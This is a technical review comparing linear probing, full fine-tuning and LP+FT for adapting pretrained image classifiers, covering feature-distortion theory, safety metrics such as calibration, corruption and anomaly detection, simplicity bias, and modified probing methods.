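Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed and finds $v = 3.5$, which is also right for the unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$.

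Fine-tuning starts from an arbitrary head, say $v = 0.25$. The first prediction is 0.25, which is far too low. Increasing either $v$ or $b_1$, the first entry of $B$, would raise it, and gradient descent increases both at once. If the steps are very small, $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-0.9375$. Training stops when $v \times b_1 = 3.5$, and the only positive values that satisfy both conditions are $b_1 = 2$ and $v = 1.75$. The second entry of $B$ stays at 1 because the training input is zero in that coordinate.

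| | Head $v$ | Extractor $B$ | Output for $(1,0)$ | Output for $(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| LP | 3.5 | (1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| FT | 1.75 | (2, 1) | 3.5 | 1.75 |
| LP+FT | 3.5 | (1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The fine-tuned head is half as large as it should be, because it has adjusted to a feature that doubled along the first coordinate. The feature for $(0, 1)$ didn't double, so the model's output for that input is half the correct value. The training loss is zero, so it doesn't show this error.

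LP+FT avoids the problem because it starts fine-tuning with $v = 3.5$. The training error is already zero, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. In a real network, probing usually leaves some error, so the features do change, but there is less error to drive the change.

The general theorem gives a minimum for the OOD error of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

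The most important term is $\varphi$, which measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ matches the ideal head $v_\star$. It is defined by $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. A better starting head shrinks $\varphi$ and so removes the guaranteed error. The cosine is larger when the pretrained features depend more on directions outside the training data. $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the OOD data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is its spread in the direction where it varies least. There are $k$ features, $w_\star$ is the correct overall rule, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features.

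The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early shouldn't be enough to fix fine-tuning. In the example, $v$ rises from 0.25 to 1.75 and stays well below 3.5. To test this on real networks, Kumar and colleagues chose the settings for both protocols using the OOD data itself, which a developer normally couldn't do. Fine-tuning's average accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%, although it overtook linear probing on the satellite images.

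Kumar and colleagues prove less about LP+FT than about fine-tuning. They prove that LP+FT has no OOD error when the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case linear probing has none either and the fine-tuning stage does nothing. They also prove that fine-tuning fits ID data better than linear probing when the features are imperfect, but they don't prove that LP+FT keeps the OOD error low in that case. The evidence that LP+FT works in practice is therefore mainly experimental.

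### What the explanation assumes

The pretrained features have to be good. If the pretrained extractor in the example had been $(1, 2)$ instead of $(1, 1)$, linear probing would output 7 for the input $(0, 1)$, while fine-tuning would output $1.75 \times 2 = 3.5$, which happens to be correct. Here the distortion cancels the error in the pretrained features. $\epsilon$ appears with a minus sign in the bound because this can happen.

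In real networks too, whether linear probing beats fine-tuning on OOD data depends on the quality of the pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues repeated Living-17 with a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on OOD data and linear probing 66%. They had chosen pretrained networks suited to each task for their main experiments, such as one trained on satellite images for the satellite task. With a less suitable network, fine-tuning may well do better than linear probing.

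The shift also has to be large for linear probing to beat fine-tuning. Linear probing lost on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, both of which closely copy the original data. If the test inputs lie along the same feature directions as the training inputs, the distortion does little harm and fine-tuning's better fit is an advantage. LP+FT was still the most accurate of the three methods on CIFAR-10.1, at 93.5%.

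The third assumption is that the network is linear, but real image networks are nonlinear. To test whether the explanation still holds for them, the team measured how far each Living-17 image's features moved during adaptation. With fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. With LP+FT, it was 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images.

The large drop under LP+FT is what the theory implies, but the gap between ID and OOD images is much smaller than in the linear model. Features in uncovered directions don't move at all in that model, but in this experiment the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID ones. Bears of different species presumably share most of their visual features, so the linear model is at best a simplified account of what happened. Part of the drop may also come from the learning rate, which is typically smaller in the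 fine-tuning stage of LP+FT.

### Later support and later limits

In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) extended the result to text. They adapted RoBERTa, a language model, to 13 text classification datasets. LP+FT changed the features less than fine-tuning alone and was more accurate on both ID and OOD data. Probing first also helped preserve features under LoRA. On one dataset, it cut the distance they moved from 10.6 to 4.6.

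The analysis approximates a network's behaviour near its starting weights, and in the linear case it reproduces the lemma that features outside the training directions stay fixed. It also shows that how far the features move depends on the size of the trained head as well as its accuracy. But all of this concerns classifiers, so it isn't evidence about chatbots.

*A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data and each can then adapt it to its own data. Full fine-tuning on one organisation's data distorted the shared features and lowered accuracy across all the organisations' data, while LP+FT kept that accuracy stable. This accuracy was also higher with LP+FT when the two methods fitted the local data equally well, so weaker local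 training is less likely to explain the difference.

How long to train the head is less settled. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, dropped the assumption that the pretrained features are nearly ideal. They define the "energy" available for changing the features as

$$E = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_y - p_0 \rVert_2$$

where $p_0$ is the model's predicted probabilities when fine-tuning begins and $e_y$ is the correct answer, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The average distance the features move is at most a constant times $E$. A long probe leaves little energy, which is a drawback if the features need to change.

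In one test they adapted networks to a flower classification task. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was 77.0% without probing, 84.9% after 200 epochs (passes through the data) of probing, and 86.8% with the probing time chosen on validation data. With a network pretrained on CIFAR-10, whose features suit flowers poorly, the figures were 60.7%, 44.0% and 63.7%, so 200 epochs of probing lowered accuracy by almost 17 points. These are all ID accuracies, so they don't show that a shorter probe is better under a shift, but they are a good reason to tune the probe's length.

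*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) challenges LP+FT more directly. It studies a nonlinear network whose task requires one feature that pretraining didn't supply. During probing, the head compensates for the missing feature by giving the existing ones the wrong weights. As the network learns the new feature during fine-tuning, those weights have to change again, and the existing features change with them. In a simulation with 20 existing features, LP+FT did well for the first epochs but then deteriorated, and its features ended up about as distorted as those from full fine-tuning.

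Two other methods did better in that simulation. One gives the inner layers a much lower learning rate than the head throughout training, and the other penalises the inner weights for moving away from their pretrained values. Kumar and colleagues had tried versions of both on Living-17 and found the opposite order:

| Protocol on Living-17 | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 97.1 | 77.7 |
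| FT, head learning ten times faster | 97.2 | 80.4 |
| FT with penalty on moving | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| LP+FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

The two results may be compatible. Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so they may have stopped LP+FT before it did much damage. Classifying animal photographs also may not require many features that ImageNet pretraining lacks, and a simulation with random inputs can't show how often real tasks require such features. Someone who uses LP+FT on a task far from the pretraining data should probably check whether performance worsens late in training, ideally on some shifted data as well.

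### When pretraining helps with a shift

LP+FT can only preserve what pretraining provided, and pretraining provides very little help when the problem is biased task data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift "in-support" if every new input could plausibly have appeared in the training data. For example, most cats in the training photographs might be indoors and most dogs outdoors, with the pattern reversed at test time. A shift is "out-of-support" if some new inputs couldn't have appeared in the training data, such as night scenes when the model was trained on daytime ones.

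Besides the tinted photographs, they tested a change in how common each class was, which is in-support, and upside-down images, which are out-of-support. As with the tints, pretraining gave substantial effective robustness only on the out-of-support shift. This held for FT, LP+FT and a variant that starts from a head built from text descriptions of the classes, so LP+FT does not remedy a biased dataset.

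This fits the theory of feature distortion, which also separates the directions the task data covers from the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show where pretraining can help, and Kumar and colleagues show how fine-tuning can lose that benefit by changing the head.

Changing the data can fix a bias that changing the protocol can't. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network that predicts hair colour can rely on gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on 64 images, all of women. Half were original portraits and half were copies edited to change only the hair colour. The network was accurate overall and had high effective robustness, measured by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The same network had very little effective robustness when fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Networks trained from scratch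 needed many more of the edited images to reach a similar accuracy, so pretraining still helped the model apply to men what it had learned from images of women.

### What the accuracy results leave open

Kumar and colleagues judged every protocol on accuracy alone, without measuring calibration or anomaly detection. None of their ten shifts applies the standard set of blurs, noise and weather effects. They also didn't test adversarial inputs. The photographs in ImageNet-A are hard for classifiers, but nobody altered them to attack a particular network.

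The theory can't fill these gaps. It covers only the squared error of a model that outputs a single number, with no stated confidence, on inputs that always have a correct answer. Well-preserved features might also help a network notice anomalies, but probing may harm calibration, since Tomihari and Sato found that it enlarges the head, which can make a model overconfident. Trivedi and colleagues later ran the missing tests on all three protocols.

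## The same protocols judged on accuracy and safety together

Trivedi and colleagues first tested accuracy and safety together in their 2022 workshop paper, on a single task. They adapted a ResNet-50 to CIFAR-10 and used STL as the OOD data. The network had been pretrained with MoCo-v2 on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, learning to match altered copies of the same picture. Linear probing (LP) ran for 200 epochs, full fine-tuning (FT) for 20, and LP+FT did both in turn. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

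| Protocol | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%, lower is better) | Anomaly detection (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 91.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 17.0 | 62.1 |
| FT | 95.6 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 13.7 | 100.0 |
| LP+FT | 94.6 | 86.6 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 64.5 |

LP+FT looks like a good choice on accuracy alone, but less so when safety is included. It was one point less accurate than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and two points more accurate on STL, but it was almost six points less accurate on corrupted images, and its calibration error was eight points higher. Compared with linear probing, the extra fine-tuning stage added three points of accuracy on clean images, did not improve accuracy on corrupted ones and made calibration worse.

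The workshop paper doesn't specify which images its calibration error column covers, but they are probably the corrupted ones. Linear probing's 17.0% matches its calibration error on corrupted images in the 2023 paper, where its calibration error on clean images is 4.1%.

Kumar and colleagues treated feature distortion as damage to avoid, but Trivedi and colleagues concluded from their table that some extra distortion may be necessary for good results on the safety metrics.

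### A perfect anomaly score

The largest gap in the table is also the hardest to believe. Fine-tuning's average AUROC over all seven sets of anomalies was 100% to four decimal places, which means that the detector separated anomalies from normal images perfectly.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's CIFAR-10 detector, which used a network's highest class probability, reached an AUROC of 89.3%. The fine-tuned network here also mislabelled more than 4% of the normal test images. It would presumably assign lower confidence to some of those than to at least a few of the anomalies, which would bring its AUROC below 100%.

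Other results in the workshop paper add to the doubt. Adding image augmentation to fine-tuning left the score at exactly 100% for each of the three methods reported. Adding one of these methods, CutMix, to the fine-tuning stage of LP+FT lowered the AUROC from 64.5% to 26.8%, far below chance. The anomalies may have been processed differently from the CIFAR-10 images, and the fine-tuned network may have picked up on a difference in sharpness or brightness. This is a guess, and checking it would require rerunning the code.

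The 2023 paper repeats the 100% figure for the same network, but its appendix also tests a larger one, a ResNet-101 pretrained with SimCLR, which is another method that uses unlabelled images. With this network, linear probing had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 96.2%, followed by fine-tuning at 91.4% and LP+FT at 89.5%. Fine-tuning led LP+FT by about two points, compared with 35 for the smaller network. It seems safest to treat the size of the anomaly result as unconfirmed, though the results for corruption and calibration don't depend on it.

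### CIFAR-10 again, with ten scores

The 2023 paper added two tasks, DomainNet and Living17. Trivedi and colleagues used the same MoCo-v2 network for CIFAR-10 and Living17. For DomainNet they used the ResNet-50 image encoder from CLIP, whose pretraining data consisted of 400 million pairs of images and text. They again averaged over three seeds, and this time they gave every protocol ten scores:

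- ID accuracy and OOD accuracy
- accuracy on two sets of corruptions
- adversarial accuracy
- calibration on ID data, on OOD data and on each set of corruptions
- anomaly detection

The table below gives the scores for CIFAR-10, with each protocol's rank in brackets. OOD accuracy is the average of the paper's separate figures for CIFAR-10.1 and STL. Calibration is 100 minus the error, so higher is better in every row.

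| Score on CIFAR-10 (%) | LP | FT | LP+FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 91.4 (3) | 95.4 (1) | 94.4 (2) |
| OOD accuracy | 81.9 (3) | 87.5 (1) | 86.8 (2) |
| Accuracy, first corruption set | 69.1 (3) | 74.3 (1) | 69.2 (2) |
| Accuracy, second corruption set | 65.5 (3) | 75.5 (1) | 67.9 (2) |
| Adversarial accuracy | 0.03 (3) | 2.31 (1) | 0.18 (2) |
| Calibration, ID | 95.9 (2) | 96.7 (1) | 95.2 (3) |
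| Calibration, first corruption set | 83.0 (2) | 83.6 (1) | 78.5 (3) |
| Calibration, second corruption set | 81.4 (2) | 84.5 (1) | 77.2 (3) |
| Calibration, OOD | 87.0 (3) | 92.3 (1) | 88.6 (2) |
| Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 62.1 (3) | 100.0 (1) | 65.1 (2) |
| **Average rank** | **2.7** | **1.0** | **2.3** |

Fine-tuning ranks first in all ten rows. LP+FT ranks second in seven and third in three, for an average rank of $(7 \times 2 + 3 \times 3)/10 = 2.3$. Linear probing ranks second in three and third in seven, for an average of 2.7. Leaving out the doubtful anomaly score doesn't change the order, or the averages to one decimal place.

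Some of these first places mean much more than others. Fine-tuning was five to eight points more accurate than LP+FT on corrupted images, a difference that a user would notice. Its first place on adversarial accuracy means almost nothing, since the attack still succeeded against almost every image. Its calibration on the first corruption set was only 0.6 points better than linear probing's. The results table doesn't report the spread between seeds, so we can't tell directly whether a gap that small would appear again in a rerun.

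The two papers allow a rough check of how much results vary when the experiment is repeated, because they used the same network, number of epochs and learning rates for probing and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Most of the results barely differ. But fine-tuning's accuracy on STL rose from 84.3% in the first paper to 85.5% in the second, while LP+FT's fell from 86.6% to 85.8%, so LP+FT's lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4. Fine-tuning's calibration error under corruption was 13.7% in the first paper and, if the column measures the same thing, 16.4% in the second. Repeating the experiment can therefore produce differences of a point or two in accuracy, or two or three in calibration.

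This matters most for OOD accuracy, the main reason to use LP+FT. Fine-tuning was ahead of LP+FT by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10.1 and also on the average of the two OOD sets. Kumar and colleagues had found LP+FT the most accurate of the three protocols on both CIFAR-10.1 and STL. On this network, the workshop paper's trade-off between OOD accuracy and safety mostly disappears, because fine-tuning was about as accurate as LP+FT on OOD data and better on corruption and calibration.

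### Living17 and DomainNet

The other two tasks gave very different results. Here are the scores other than calibration:

| Score (%) | Living17: LP | Living17: FT | Living17: LP+FT | DomainNet: LP | DomainNet: FT | DomainNet: LP+FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 95.2 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 89.1 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| OOD accuracy | 81.2 | 71.7 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 45.2 | 79.9 |
| Accuracy, first corruption set | 70.1 | 70.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 51.9 | 63.4 |
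| Accuracy, second corruption set | 73.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 60.2 | 27.4 | 59.8 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 23.5 | 15.6 | 21.4 | 17.7 | 41.6 | 19.3 |
| Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 99.1 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 90.2 |

On Living17, LP+FT was the best protocol on everything in the table except adversarial accuracy. It was also much better calibrated than fine-tuning on both sets of corruptions and on ID data, where its calibration error was 2.2% against 11.3%. On the unfamiliar animals in the OOD data, LP+FT had the highest accuracy but the least reliable confidences of the three protocols, with a calibration error of 12.6% against 7.1% for fine-tuning. Living17 overlaps with the pretraining data, which favours protocols that keep the pretrained features.

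On DomainNet, where the networks learned from sketches, fine-tuning was 35 points behind the other protocols on OOD data. More surprisingly, it was also 13 points behind linear probing on held-out sketches, although Trivedi and colleagues report high training accuracy for it. They suspect it learned shortcuts that fit the training sketches and little else.

Fine-tuning is a weak baseline on DomainNet. In the ten shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested, fine-tuning was on average two points better than linear probing on ID data, and its OOD deficit was at most about 24 points. The settings probably account for part of the difference. Fine-tuning from a random head used a learning rate of 0.0003, while the fine-tuning stage of LP+FT used 0.0000003, a thousand times smaller. LP+FT also froze the batch-normalisation layers, which standardise a network's features using statistics from the training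 data. The two methods therefore differ in their starting head, their learning rate and whether those layers can adapt. Adding image augmentation to fine-tuning raised its ID accuracy from 76.1% to as much as 82.5%.

A later study, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), found the opposite order for OOD data. It compared seven fine-tuning strategies, each trained on six domains. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. The other strategies differed little from one another. Fine-tuning's collapse on DomainNet should therefore not be expected on all data in a new style.

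The same badly fitted network had the highest adversarial accuracy, at 41.6%, while the other two were below 20%. Under attack, it kept 55% of its accuracy on clean sketches, compared with about 20% for linear probing. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* offers a partial explanation. It links adversarial robustness to low-level features that attacks exploit and OOD robustness to features that transfer between kinds of data, so a network could do well on one and badly on the other. It also describes a trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness, which is consistent with this network being both the least accurate and the most robust to attack.

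The fine-tuned network's apparent resistance to attack on DomainNet could also come from a weakness in the attack. The attack relies on the gradient of the loss, and on some networks that gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction, so the attack misses changes to the image that would fool the network. Running the attack for more steps, or testing the fine-tuned network on images altered to fool the linear probe, would help to tell the two explanations apart, but the paper reports only the ten-step attack. On Living17 fine-tuning had the worst adversarial accuracy, so the DomainNet result doesn't support a general claim that fine-tuning makes networks harder to attack. A developer who chose the fine-tuned DomainNet network for its resistance to attacks would also have to accept that it mislabels more than half of all OOD images.

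The table leaves out calibration because the paper's numbers for DomainNet are inconsistent. Its main table gives linear probing 90.5% on the first corruption set and 92.6% on OOD data, but a later table gives 92.6% and 90.1% for the same two scores. The appendix gives fine-tuning's OOD calibration as 56.0%, while both earlier tables give 63.8%. Some values are probably in the wrong columns. All three tables put the protocols in the same order, with linear probing best and fine-tuning worst, but with the columns in doubt it would be unwise to rely on these values.

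### What average ranks hide

To compare protocols across all three tasks, Trivedi and colleagues rank them on each score within each task and then average over the tasks:

$$\bar{r}_{p,m} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} r_{p,m,d}$$

where $r_{p,m,d}$ is the rank of protocol $p$ on score $m$ for task $d$. LP+FT had the best average rank on ID accuracy, OOD accuracy, both corruption accuracies and anomaly detection. Fine-tuning was best on adversarial accuracy and OOD calibration. Linear probing was best calibrated on ID data and on the second corruption set, and all three protocols tied at 2.00 for calibration on the first. Averaging the ten published ranks gives 1.73 for LP+FT, 2.10 for linear probing and 2.13 for fine-tuning, which is why the team chose LP+FT as the protocol to improve.

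Ranks allow metrics on very different scales to be combined, whereas directly averaging an adversarial accuracy of 2% with an AUROC of 99% would make little sense. But ranking discards the size of each difference, and in this study the sizes vary greatly. For anomaly detection, LP+FT has an average rank of 1.33 and fine-tuning 2.00. LP+FT beat fine-tuning by less than two points on DomainNet and by about one on Living17, but lost by 35 on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC over the three tasks reverses the ranking, with 95.5% for fine-tuning and 84.9% for LP+FT. Ranking limits the effect of the suspicious 100%, but it would also have hidden a genuine 35-point failure.

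Conversely, a trivial difference in scores can change a rank. With three protocols and three tasks, swapping two adjacent protocols on one task moves each one's average rank by a third of a point. The published average ranks for OOD accuracy, 1.33 for LP+FT and 2.67 for fine-tuning, match the scores only if CIFAR-10 is ranked by STL accuracy alone, where LP+FT led by 0.4 points. If it is ranked by the average of its two OOD sets, the average ranks become 1.67 and 2.33, and LP+FT still comes first but by half the margin.

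The overall average also depends on which scores it includes. Four of the ten measure calibration and only one measures anomaly detection, so calibration gets four times as much weight. If the four calibration ranks count as a single score, LP+FT's average improves to 1.58, and fine-tuning (2.15) moves ahead of linear probing (2.21).

There's no single correct way to weight the measures. A hospital may well care more about calibration on shifted data than on familiar scans, which would be a reason to keep the columns separate. *TRACER* (2026), which proposes a way to fine-tune CLIP networks on ImageNet, uses a different mix. It compares its method with LP+FT on accuracy and expected calibration error, so calibration counts for half of the comparison.

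The column for the second corruption score measures different things on different datasets. For CIFAR-10 and Living17, the score comes from the extra set of ten corruptions. For DomainNet, Trivedi and colleagues explain in a footnote that it comes from applying the usual 15 to photographs, while the network was trained on sketches. The DomainNet score therefore tests corruption and distribution shift together. Fine-tuning's 27.4% in this column and its 45.2% on OOD data partly reflect the same weakness, and the average counts it twice.

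An average rank is a reasonable way to pick a starting point for further research. Someone choosing a network to deploy would learn more from the scores themselves, ideally after setting a minimum acceptable value for each.

### How far the features had to move

In the 2023 paper, Trivedi and colleagues argue that the best protocol changes mainly because the tasks need different amounts of feature change. They measured that change with CKA, where lower values mean more change. The table lists the CKA values next to average ranks on the six scores other than calibration. Leaving calibration out keeps the doubtful DomainNet columns from affecting the comparison.

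| Task | CKA after FT | CKA after LP+FT | Average rank: LP | Average rank: FT | Average rank: LP+FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| DomainNet | 0.61 | 0.92 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Living17 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

On Living17 and DomainNet, LP+FT hardly changed the features and did well, while fine-tuning changed them a lot and did worse. On CIFAR-10, LP+FT changed the features considerably, but fine-tuning changed them even more and did better. The paper concludes that fine-tuning suits tasks that need a lot of feature change, while LP+FT or linear probing suits tasks that need little. This is plausible, since CIFAR-10's images are much smaller and coarser than the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining, and the pretrained features may therefore fit them poorly.

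The paper names linear probing as the most effective protocol on DomainNet, but that result depends on the calibration scores. Over all ten scores, linear probing averages 1.6 and LP+FT averages 1.7. Without calibration, LP+FT is ahead, so fine-tuning is best on CIFAR-10 and LP+FT is best on the other two datasets.

However, CKA measures how far the features moved, while the explanation is about how far they needed to move. Fine-tuning changed the features most on DomainNet, where its CKA fell to 0.61, yet the fine-tuned network was the worst of the three there. The paper's ordering relies instead on LP+FT, whose CKA depends on its learning rate. At a rate of 0.0000003, the features can't move far, however much change is needed. Trivedi and colleagues report that LP+FT needed small learning rates and frozen batch normalisation to perform acceptably, which is some evidence that large changes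 were harmful. Adapting one network to one task at several learning rates and plotting every score against CKA would provide more convincing evidence.

With only three tasks, many other differences could explain the pattern. For example, DomainNet used a different pretrained network from the other two, and Living17 reuses pretraining data. A developer can get a similar hint without CKA by comparing the ID accuracy of fine-tuning and linear probing. Fine-tuning was four points better on CIFAR-10, no better on Living17 and 13 points worse on DomainNet. This separates CIFAR-10 from the other two, as the CKA values for LP+FT do.

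The ResNet-101 test suggests that neither hint is reliable, because it keeps CIFAR-10 as the task and changes only the pretrained network. Fine-tuning again beat linear probing by about four points on ID data, so by this sign the features again needed to change. But fine-tuning no longer won everywhere:

| CIFAR-10 with ResNet-101 (%) | LP | FT | LP+FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 93.0 | 97.2 | 96.9 |
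| OOD accuracy | 90.8 | 87.6 | 93.9 |
| Calibration, ID | 97.9 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| Calibration, first corruption set | 90.1 | 84.3 | 80.3 |
| Calibration, second corruption set | 90.1 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| Calibration, OOD | 93.0 | 88.6 | 90.3 |
| Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 96.2 | 91.4 | 89.5 |

Linear probing had the best calibration in all four conditions, and LP+FT had the best OOD accuracy, about six points above fine-tuning. Across the ten scores as printed, the average rank is 1.8 for fine-tuning, 1.9 for linear probing and 2.3 for LP+FT. The best protocol appears to depend on the pretrained network as well as the task, so these rankings may not hold for a newer network.

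This appendix table also has faults. It lists a CKA of 0.07 for linear probing, but frozen features must have a CKA of 1, so the table can't show whether the larger network's features changed less. It also lists adversarial accuracies of 71% to 81%, while the smaller network never got above 2.3% on the same task. Those values are more plausible as accuracies on corrupted images, so the heading may be wrong. The remaining columns have no obvious errors. They show that on CIFAR-10, as with the smaller network, LP+FT was worse calibrated than plain fine-tuning on clean images and on both sets of corruptions.

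## Explanations for the safety shortfall and attempts to repair it

On CIFAR-10, LP+FT changed the pretrained features less than plain fine-tuning did, but it was less accurate on corrupted images and worse calibrated, so limiting feature distortion is not enough to make an adapted model safe. Trivedi and colleagues add a second explanation, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Tomihari and Sato offer another explanation, that probing enlarges the final layer's weights. Each explanation comes with a repair, which can be used to test it to some extent.

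### Simplicity bias and the dominoes test

Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass. A network could recognise cows by their shape or by the green background, and both rules fit the data. The background is easier to learn, so the network may ignore the shape and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Trivedi and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues, who measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A boundary that depends only on a simple feature can pass very close to the training examples, so a small corruption or attack may push an image across it. Simplicity bias might therefore affect safety as well as OOD accuracy.

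To measure the bias, the team built "dominoes", each joining a CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten MNIST digit. The picture determines the correct label, but each class also has its own digit, such as 2 for birds. In three versions of the training data, the digit matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

The team adapted the same MoCo-v2 network as before, then tested it on dominoes with pictures from STL. The digits still matched the labels in one test set but were random in the other, where they matched only 10% of the time. A network that used only the digit would score about 100% on the first set and 10% on the second.

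| Accuracy (%) | 95% correlation: matching digits | 95%: random digits | 99%: matching | 99%: random | 100%: matching | 100%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 91.6 | 79.1 | 93.9 | 78.6 | 95.1 | 77.0 |
| FT | 98.1 | 60.2 | 99.3 | 36.3 | 97.9 | 27.0 |
| LP+FT | 97.9 | 84.2 | 94.8 | 78.1 | 95.9 | 75.5 |
| Training from scratch | 91.2 | 18.2 | 96.0 | 12.0 | 94.4 | 10.6 |

Fine-tuning relied on the digits far more than the other two protocols. At 95% correlation, it lost 38 points when the digits became random, while linear probing lost 12 and LP+FT lost 14. At 100%, fine-tuning lost 71 points, linear probing 18 and LP+FT 20. By this measure, LP+FT relied on the digits slightly more than linear probing did, but at 95% it was more accurate on both test sets and had the best accuracy of the three protocols with random digits.

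The 100% version is a harsh test, because nothing in its training data indicates that the picture matters rather than the digit. The 95% version is probably closer to real data, where shortcuts usually have exceptions.

### How much the dominoes explain

Simplicity bias could well explain why fine-tuning on DomainNet fitted the training sketches but did badly on new ones. It is a much weaker explanation for the CIFAR-10 results. Fine-tuning was the protocol most prone to the bias on dominoes made from CIFAR-10 pictures, yet it ranked first on all ten scores on ordinary CIFAR-10. Perhaps ordinary CIFAR-10 has no shortcut as easy to learn as a digit, but then it's unclear why LP+FT should suffer from simplicity bias there.

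The paper's argument about LP+FT is less direct. LP+FT stays close to the probe's solution, so if the probe relies on simple features, the final network may do the same and never learn the complex features that the task needs. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) supports the idea that a probe can have this bias by showing that a max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes, favours simple features. Whitening, which rescales the features to be uncorrelated and vary equally, made probes more robust on several benchmarks with misleading correlations.

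Whether less simplicity bias is always safer is another matter. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the bias of CLIP networks by changing their activation functions or normalisation layers, and then fine-tuned them. They measured the bias as a ratio,

$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{S^l}{S^h}$$

where $S^l$ is the network's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image and $S^h$ is its sensitivity to fine detail. With a ResNet-50, a smoother activation function raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely by reducing the sensitivity to fine detail.

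Networks with a stronger simplicity bias did better on OOD data, while those with a weaker one did better against direct attacks such as projected gradient descent. "Simple" means something different here than it does for dominoes, since a smooth function of the image could still ignore the digit. But the result makes it less likely that a single adjustment to simplicity bias would improve every safety metric.

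*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that whether the bias helps also depends on the data. It trained networks on MNIST digits with an extra, misleading pixel. Standard gradient descent did better than Muon, an optimiser that learns different features more evenly, when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. These networks weren't adapted from pretrained ones, but a preference for the dominant feature should also help adapted networks when that feature is the right one.

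### Three modified probes

Trivedi and colleagues tried to repair LP+FT by making the probing stage harder. This adds little computation because the extractor stays frozen, so the extra work involves only the features $h$ and the classifier $g_\theta$.

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(g_\theta(h), y) + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big[p(y\mid g_\theta(h))\,\Vert\,p(y\mid g_\theta(h+\delta))\big]$$

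The KL term measures how much the predicted probabilities change when $\delta$ is added to the features. At each step, the method searches for the $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$ that changes the probabilities most, then trains the classifier so that this $\delta$ changes them less. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Uncertainty-driven perturbations (UDP) look for the small change that makes the classifier least certain:

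$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon} \mathcal{H}(g_\theta(h+\delta)), \qquad \mathcal{H} = -\sum_c \hat{y}_c\log\hat{y}_c$$

Here $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is highest when all classes are equally likely. Training the classifier to label these ambiguous features correctly should leave a wide margin around each example.

The third method trains $k$ sparse probes together and averages their weights:

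$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(g_{\theta_i}(h), y), \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

The team tried 5, 10 and 20 probes. They hoped the probes would use different features, so that the average wouldn't depend on any one simple feature.

On the dominoes, all three methods, each followed by fine-tuning, beat ordinary LP+FT by at least two points when the digits were random. UDP scored up to four points lower when applied only during fine-tuning than when applied during probing. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that once a probe fits the data using the digit, its errors are too small for fine-tuning to learn much from the picture.

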